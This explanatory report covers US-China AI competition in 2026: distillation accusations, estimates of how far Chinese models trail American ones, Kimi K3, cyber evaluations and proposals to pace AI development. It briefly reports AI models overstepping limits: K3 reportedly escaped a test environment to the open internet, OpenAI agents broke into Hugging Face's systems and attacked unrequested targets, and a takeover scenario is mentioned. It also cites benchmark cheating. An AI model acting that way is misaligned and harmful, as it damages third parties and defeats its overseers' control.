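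On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies mostly wanted Claude's skills in reasoning, programming and using software tools.

The White House took up the complaint on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He also said that the copies lacked the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The government planned to share information with American developers and help them coordinate their defences. Lawfare doubted that this would worry Chinese developers much.

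Anthropic's later figures were far larger. In June it told lawmakers that people affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, Lawfare reported. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies. It gave totals for five of them, over periods of different lengths, so daily averages are easier to compare:

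| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime. In February, Anthropic had attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times its February figure.

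Some of the exchanges may not have been used as training examples. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and kept at least some of the answers for training.

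On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai (Zhipu) and StepFun of distillation. The agencies called it "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs left out the cost of distilled data. They said only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

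China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and without legal basis. It also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, which is different from denying that it took place. The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. By then the Trump administration had considered banning advanced Chinese models. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment.

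Outsiders cannot easily check the accusations, because the American companies hold the records. Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, partly by matching account data to particular staff. Some evidence is public. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, and one user found that Kimi K3 did so about one time in ten. However, a model could pick up this habit from Claude's answers on the open web, and the habit does not show how much those answers improved the model.

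Anthropic supports export controls, so it has an interest in how people interpret distillation. It argues that distillation explains much of the Chinese progress that others take as proof that the controls have failed.

### How much distillation explains

Lambert tried to judge the February accusations by the amount of text involved. If each exchange held 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, used about 20 billion tokens of this kind, and he thought ten times as many would be reasonable. He concluded that the data could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but doubted that it was crucial to the Chinese companies' abilities. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter.

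His conclusion may not hold for the September figures. Under the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Anthropic also says that distillation considerably improved models in its own experiments, which used fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying is unlikely to make up for a shortage of compute. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be wasteful if they could copy the results. But some of those experiments may be about how to distil well, which Lambert considers a difficult research problem in itself.

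Kimi K3 intensified the disagreement in July 2026. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told DW that talent, infrastructure and resources explained much of the model's success. According to The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, credited a small, talented team, strong research and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

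The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought distillation from Claude was clearly part of the explanation and "nothing close to the whole story". He attributed many of the gains to the model's sheer size. He also quotes the only numerical breakdown, a guess by the independent researcher Gavin Leech about why Kimi K3 did unusually well on standard tests:

| Source of the gain | Share |
|---|---|
| Tuning the model to the tests | 25% |
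| Tuning it to common uses, and shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating and exploiting flaws in scoring | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| New ideas that leading Western models did not already use | 10% |
| Underlying gains that carry over to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |

Leech thought only 3 of the 15 percentage points for distillation came from imitating Claude's answers, and the other 12 from using frontier models as judges, either to grade data that Moonshot had generated or to choose the best of its own model's attempts.

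These figures break down one model's unusually high scores, not Chinese progress as a whole, and they have no separate entries for compute or published research. They also depend on what counts as progress. The factors in the first three rows, which make up 65% of the total, mostly raise test scores without improving the model's other work as much. Excluding them raises distillation's share from 15% to 43%.

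Opinions therefore range from distillation being "the core" of Chinese development to its making only a small contribution, and everyone outside the Chinese companies is guessing. The evidence best supports a middle position. Companies would hardly make 150 million exchanges with a model if they learned nothing from it, but Claude's answers could not have given Moonshot the compute or engineering needed to train a model as large as Kimi K3.

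Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a better test of how much distillation matters. In October the company reported that they had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to collect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). If distillation from Claude matters a great deal, Chinese models trained after that should fall further behind, unless their developers turn to other American models. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff have already done something similar, switching to an older Claude model and another American company's best model when safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model frustrated their attempts to copy its hacking skills. The November rule on renting chips will complicate the test because it could slow Chinese developers at the same time.

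### Borrowing in the other direction

American companies, such as the programming software maker Cursor, also build on Chinese open-weight models, usually with permission. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American start-ups urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, because losing it would make them less competitive. China's commerce ministry says that many American AI companies have distilled Chinese models, though Chen and Li name none of these companies.

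Research methods also spread between the two countries. mtslive writes in *America First* that Chinese developers pioneered several techniques now central to the design of American models. At the frontier, Chinese developers probably gain more from this exchange. American developers get cheaper ways to build models they could have built anyway, while Chinese developers can also learn from abilities their own models don't yet have.

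### What dependence does to a lead

The best evidence that a leader's release helps its followers is Anthropic's account of MiniMax's distillation campaign. Anthropic says that when it launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A leader that releases better models sooner also gives such a follower better training material sooner.

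Mtslive applied this to the 2026 proposal to slow AI development, reasoning that if Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing American models might slow Chinese ones too, without a treaty. Mtslive called the idea speculation and suggested measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models.

A simple formula shows why that measurement would matter. Let f be the share of the follower's progress that depends on new work by the leader. If the leader stops for d months, the follower loses that share and keeps the rest, so the leader loses:

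Lead lost = (1 − f) × d months

The following figures illustrate the formula for a leader that is nine months ahead and stops for six. Nobody has measured f, and both values are invented.

| Share that depends on the leader (f) | Lead lost | Lead left | Delay that would use up the whole lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.8 months | 4.2 months | 11 months |
| 0.7 | 1.8 months | 7.2 months | 30 months |

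The formula also applies when the leader speeds up. If the leader fits an extra six months' worth of progress into the same period, its lead grows by 4.8 months when f is 0.2 but by only 1.8 months when f is 0.7. In the second case, the follower gets most of the benefit, and the leader's effort mainly makes both sides advance faster.

Leech's 15% is not an estimate of f. A follower also learns from the leader's published research and from seeing which products and methods work, so f should be larger than the share that comes from distillation. But a follower nine months behind could keep learning from models the leader had already released, so a pause might hardly slow it at first. In that case, the leader would lose more of its lead than the formula predicts.

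Followers can distil only the models they can access. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. A leader that kept improving its models but delayed releasing them could slow its followers without slowing its own progress. As before, its lead would grow by f × d, or 4.2 months after a six-month delay if f is 0.7. But the public would get new models later, and the leader would give up a lot of income, since a company like Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models.

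American companies have so far protected their models while continuing to sell them, and the largest technology companies have kept increasing their spending on data centres. This fits the prediction that leaders will guard their work against copying, and does not suggest that copying has made them invest less. However, copying has made their models less open. Claude now gives only a summary of its reasoning, because Anthropic wants to make the text less useful to anyone training a rival. Competition from DeepSeek had the opposite effect in early 2025, when it pushed OpenAI to show users more of its models' reasoning.

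## Kimi K3 and the dispute over how far behind Chinese models are

After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some analysts concluded that Chinese models were only weeks behind American ones. Two months earlier, US government testers had estimated that the best Chinese model was eight months behind. In theoretical models of races, a leader's caution depends on the size of its lead, so a wrong estimate of the gap could cause developers and officials to take needless risks or feel safer than they are.

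### The model and its price

Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 104 billion on each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). TechInformed reports that Moonshot launched it on 16 July and published the weights ten days later under a custom licence. Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on at least 64 connected AI chips, so most users have to rent it from Moonshot or another host.

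Moonshot admitted that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's general index, about level with Claude Opus 4.8. It ranked first on Arena for website programming, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley* (2026).

DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Moonshot priced K3 much closer to its American rivals' models. The figures below come from Taboga (2026), *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. The last column shows the cost of running each model on every test in Artificial Analysis's index.

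| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens per second | Cost of all the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | 73 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | 58 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | 69 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | 33 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | $4.40 | 177 | $712 |

K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the tests on K3 cost only 29% less. K3 produced about 130 million tokens, compared with 63 million for the median model, and was the slowest model in the comparison.

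Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's work optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on chips. If so, K3 sped up its own development, though Moonshot does not estimate how much time this saved.

### Share prices and rival releases

American share indices fell about as much after K3 as after R1, but different companies suffered the largest losses:

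| | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not yet listed | −35.1% |

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, argues that R1 made investors question how many chips AI would need, whereas K3 only added another good supplier at existing prices. The added competition was worst for Zhipu, which had made the top-ranked open-weight model until then, and for MiniMax. Unlike Alibaba, neither has a large business outside AI to rely on.

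Taboga does not claim that K3 caused these falls. Companies were reporting results that week, investors were already revaluing chipmakers, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Those events could account for much of Nvidia's loss, but they hardly explain why Zhipu lost a third of its value while Alibaba lost less than 1%.

By October, Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. This is evidence against the idea that fierce domestic competition makes lagging Chinese developers abandon frontier research, although Zhipu might have released GLM-5.3 at the same time even if K3 had never come out.

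A few days after K3's launch, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place on Artificial Analysis's index. Google also released new models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some commentators suspected that American companies hold finished models in reserve to respond to rival launches, but Taboga found no public evidence of this. Training a frontier model takes longer than a few days, so K3 can at most have changed when these models were launched. There is better evidence that R1 affected release timing, because Altman said after it came out that OpenAI would bring releases forward.

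American businesses began moving work to Chinese models before K3 appeared. According to Tom's Hardware, the chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said the company uses GLM-5.2 and Kimi models and has cut its AI spending nearly in half while using more tokens. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, the share of tokens going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Use of those models still grew almost fortyfold, because total traffic grew more than a hundredfold. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so the shift was probably smaller elsewhere.

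### The threat to block Chinese models

Some American officials had wanted to restrict Chinese models since 2025. The Commerce Department drafted rules that summer, but advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked them, according to The Decoder. K3 and White House staff changes then strengthened supporters of restrictions. The options included putting Chinese developers on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and making American companies that host Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) pointed out that a ban could lock in OpenAI and Anthropic's dominance.

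Security is a legitimate reason to restrict Chinese models. Just Security cites the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike's finding that R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. A defence contractor could end up with such code. Just Security still expects a ban to fail, because nobody can recall weights already downloaded. A company can also run a Chinese model on its own machines without sending any data to China, so banning the developer's online service would address a different risk from banning the model itself.

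On 24 July a large group of American technology companies, including Nvidia and most of the country's AI developers, published an open letter defending open-weight models. Taboga summarises its objections to a blanket ban: American firms would lose access to cheap models, domestic suppliers would face less competition, and adoption might slow. Nvidia's position is unsurprising because it sells chips to anyone who runs an open model. The AI developers' support is more telling, since a ban would have removed some of their competitors.

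K3 also revived David Sacks's argument, made after R1, that regulation helps China. Semafor quoted a Bloomberg columnist who called China's advances a possible "gift" to American AI companies because they strengthened the case against regulation. K3 is weak evidence for that case. Trump had revoked Biden's main AI order 18 months earlier, and Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so federal rules cannot explain how Moonshot got so close.

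In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) listed three decisions facing the US government: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to spread American AI abroad. The White House's AI framework that summer did not settle whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. It relied on voluntary cooperation from developers and left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

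The firmest action came in October, when the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. Global Times (2026) reported the order from an Energy Department notice that cited risks to data and supply chains. Australia had banned DeepSeek from its government systems in February 2025, well before K3. The American order applied only to DeepSeek, although Moonshot's K3 had revived the calls for a ban. It did not stop private companies from using Chinese models, and Amazon began offering GLM-5.3 to its cloud customers the same month.

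### How testers measure a lead

To measure the American lead in months, a tester gives a Chinese model a set of tasks, finds the date when American models first did equally well, and counts the months in between. The answer depends on the tasks, how the tester combines the scores, and what counts as "equally well".

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, on nine sets of tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using item response theory, a method from the design of school exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

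P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12 times as high. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance. V4 Pro performed most like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

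DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA, a public science test that DeepSeek and others have long used, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, but can't easily tune it to a test the developer has never seen. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish.

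*How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 tests, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did better than V4 Pro. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, then four months old.

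*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI first gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. AISI then had each model attack a simulated company network ten times. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the simulated attacks less because it has fewer of them, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models.

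Epoch AI estimates the lag with a general index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average difference in score was eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI's rule is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of many resamples of the test scores. If the open model's score had to be higher outright, the lag would be six months.

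Stanford University's 2026 AI Index compared models using user votes instead of test scores. In March 2026, the best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in the Arena ratings, Global Times reported. That percentage means little because Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, where the difference in points matters and the ratio doesn't. If the two models were rated 1,500 and 1,460, for example, users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings would cut the gap to 1.6%, but users would still prefer the American model's answer equally often. Converting the gap into months would also require knowing how fast the ratings rise.

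### What testers found in Kimi K3

Two days after K3's launch, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). He was roughly right on Artificial Analysis's index, where K3 scored above GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released 12 weeks earlier.

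Government testers got a different result in cybersecurity a week after the launch. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with GLM-5.2 and the American models that were best at hacking:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
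| Tasks in which the model gained full control of the target program | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable American models succeeded in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so even a complete attack does not show that K3 could break into a well-protected company. The joint assessment does not estimate the lag in months and covers only hacking. It is still good evidence that a model can be close to the frontier on a general index but well behind in a particular skill.

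K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary that K3 had also escaped a test environment and reached the open internet in August. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer, so the problem is not limited to Chinese models.

Khanna's letter also raised doubts about CAISI, which had lost two directors since April, one of them after four days, and had stopped publishing its tests for censorship in Chinese models. Khanna cited reports that others in the government had blocked CAISI from publishing some of its assessments. The published results may therefore be an incomplete record of what CAISI found, though this does not discredit them.

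### Converting points into months

A lead in months depends on how fast the leader is moving as well as on how far ahead it is:

Lead in months = difference in points ÷ points the frontier gains per month

Epoch AI's averages of eight points and four months imply a frontier that gains two points a month. Suppose it sped up to three points a month and the best open models kept pace, staying eight points behind:

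| Frontier's gain per month | Difference | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 points | 8 months |
| 2 points | 8 points | 4 months |
| 3 points | 8 points | 2.7 months |

The lead would fall from four months to under three, even though the followers' models would be no closer in ability. If AI development is speeding up, this effect may explain some of Chinese developers' apparent progress in catching up.

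The rate of two points a month is illustrative. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 in April 2026, a gain of about one point a month. At that rate, an eight-point gap is a lag of about eight months, the same as CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro. Epoch AI's own figure is lower, partly because it uses a lenient rule for deciding when a model has caught up.

The best measure of the gap depends on the decision. A hospital that needs to secure its computers before hackers can download a powerful model cares about how many months Chinese models are behind. A government that fears a rival's stronger weapons or more productive economy should care more about the difference in ability, which could stay the same while the lead in months shrinks.

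### Open, Chinese and unreleased models

Several of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, but people often quote them as comparisons between China and the United States. The two gaps are usually similar because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, but they can differ. At the end of March 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than any open-weight model, so the gap between China and the United States was a little smaller than the gap between open-weight and closed models.

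A developer's best open-weight model may be weaker than the best model it can build. In August 2025 OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and the closed GPT-5 within two days of each other. They scored 140.8 and 150.0 respectively on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI already knew how to build a better model than gpt-oss-120b, so the difference reflected which model's weights it chose to publish. A Chinese developer that kept its best model closed would likewise look further behind in a study of open models than it really was.

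Unreleased models also make the gap harder to estimate. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public test results and warns that leading American developers do not always release their best models. In CAISI's July assessment, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, scored 57% on a test of writing software exploits, compared with 41% for the publicly available GPT-5.5.

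Delays before release can also make a lead look smaller than it is. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and spends three months on safety testing before releasing it, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good model in July and releases it at once. The releases would be three months apart, although the American company finished its model six months earlier. Chinese developers may also hold models back, so the true lead could be longer or shorter than the gap between release dates.

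### Whether the lead is shrinking

The lead was once much larger. Some experts put it at three years or more after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Chow reported. Estimates made since the start of 2026 range from a few weeks to eight months for the best models:

| Source | Models compared | Skills tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, April 2026 | Five fields | 8 months |
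| Epoch AI | Open-weight models with all models, January–May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with American models, June 2026 | Four fields | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 with closed models, June 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Fedasiuk | Chinese with American models, July 2026 | General judgement | Weeks |
| Experts cited by Khanna | Chinese with American models, August 2026 | General judgement | 3–6 months |
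| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 with closed models, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The estimates in the table use different tests and rules, so they do not show a trend over time. Comparisons that keep roughly the same method are more useful, but their results differ on whether the gap is shrinking. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity shrank between 2025 and June 2026, and CAISI's overall estimate fell from eight months to six between V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap has grown slightly from its earlier average of three months and seven points, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, though the change is small enough to be noise. The American lead in Arena's ratings also grew, from 1.7% in February 2025 to 2.7% in March 2026, and *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1.

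The evidence therefore indicates that the US lead shrank substantially until early 2025 and has shown no clear trend since. The lead shrinks when a Chinese developer releases a strong model and recovers when an American developer does, as it did when Anthropic released Opus 5 a few days after K3. An estimate made just after a Chinese release will therefore be lower than an average over several months. Fedasiuk's estimate of "weeks" described the lead at such a moment. Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months is at or above the high end of most of the other estimates.

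Tests of hacking ability may soon show the gap more clearly. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its four-to-seven-month estimate did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps, and K3 had not done so by July. But in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack.

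## The 2026 proposal to slow AI development and the objection from China's progress

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading American companies agreed that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. Much of the argument since then has been about how much China's progress limits their response. If the best Chinese models are nine months behind, American developers could in principle stop development for nine months before losing first place.

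### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper describing two possible versions of 2028. Anthropic argued that if Chinese models were level with or just behind American ones, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate. *Racing to the Precipice* makes a similar prediction. As evidence of weak safety practices in China, Anthropic reported that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had published tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The paper gave no example of an American company that had cut its testing because of a Chinese rival.

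In the better scenario for the United States, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, and democracies use that time to set rules for AI. In the worse scenario, the gaps stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy, army and hacking operations. Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go best while the United States is far ahead.

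The paper argued for a longer lead partly on safety grounds, but it gave more space to the danger of the Chinese government using AI for repression and military advantage. It did not propose slowing American development. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questioned the paper's assumption that the next two years would decide the competition, and pointed out that Amodei had offered a similar pair of scenarios in January 2025.

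Three weeks after publishing the paper, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By then, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors. Anthropic did not offer to pause alone, reasoning that a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead (Quartz, 2026).

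### From the July letter to the November plan

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,171 signatures. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

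The letter called for the ability to slow AI development but did not specify when to use it. This made the letter easy to support, and Fortune (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI development to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of such agents could take over the entire internet.

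In 2023 he had thought a pause pointless, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He believed researchers could learn a great deal from current models. He also believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on safety work.

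Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, chiefly China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

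Amodei's sequel, published on 30 November, turned the plan into an outline for legislation. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and to set speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The government could also block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their capabilities. Every frontier developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety and security work, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

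### Support and objections in the United States

Amodei's competitors backed the September essay within days. Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward". Hassabis linked it to his own proposal for a standards body to test frontier models before release. General agreement commits a company to little. Altman's promise about evaluators is more significant because outsiders can see whether he keeps it.

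The main political objection was that slowing down would give China the lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). But Amodei had also rejected a moratorium, for much the same reason. He disagrees with Johnson about whether the United States can take any step short of a moratorium without losing that edge, and about whether companies will be careful enough without a law.

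Trump's remark assumes that somebody will win for good. Anthropic's May paper disputes this, warning that calling the competition a "race" can falsely suggest a finish line. Yet Amodei also warns that if China led in AI, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States needs strong AI but asks how a better model would produce such dominance. Drones also require minerals, factories, trained engineers and military units. If a short Chinese lead in models would do limited harm, American developers could accept a slowdown longer than their present lead.

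Other critics found the plan too weak. The blogger thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows and that a developer could pass the proposed risk assessments without being safe. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition to a pause is due to concern about competition with China and how much to his belief that developers can build advanced AI safely.

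### A lead as time to spend

Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead, and that they should first make their lead as large as possible. A country nine months ahead can spend up to nine months on extra safety work before a rival that maintains its pace catches up.

By his own estimate, the current American lead is too short for his plan. He hopes to gain a year or two, but estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even a 12-month lead would give him only the minimum he wants, and using all of it would leave the two countries in the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic's paper warns about. A lead of 12 to 24 months would come closer to being enough, which helps explain why he supports stricter export controls as well as a slowdown.

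Developers can also use each month of a lead only once. If they take six months of a nine-month lead to address one danger, they have three months left for the next, unless they speed up again or Chinese developers slow down.

Nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at GovAI, asked people in Washington and got no clear answer. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans keep finding new Chinese advantages to worry about, however far behind Chinese models are in tests. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity does not help a developer that lacks chips. People also worry about researchers returning to China, although 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025.

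If Qian is right, a longer lead might never result in a slowdown, because officials would always want to extend the lead further. Anthropic's target of a 12-to-24-month lead does not solve this problem, because the company has not said that American developers should start slowing down once they reach it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision in November is the best available test of whether a leading developer will use its time for caution. The company postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human values and intentions. He promised a longer delay if the work was not good enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety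 concerns*.

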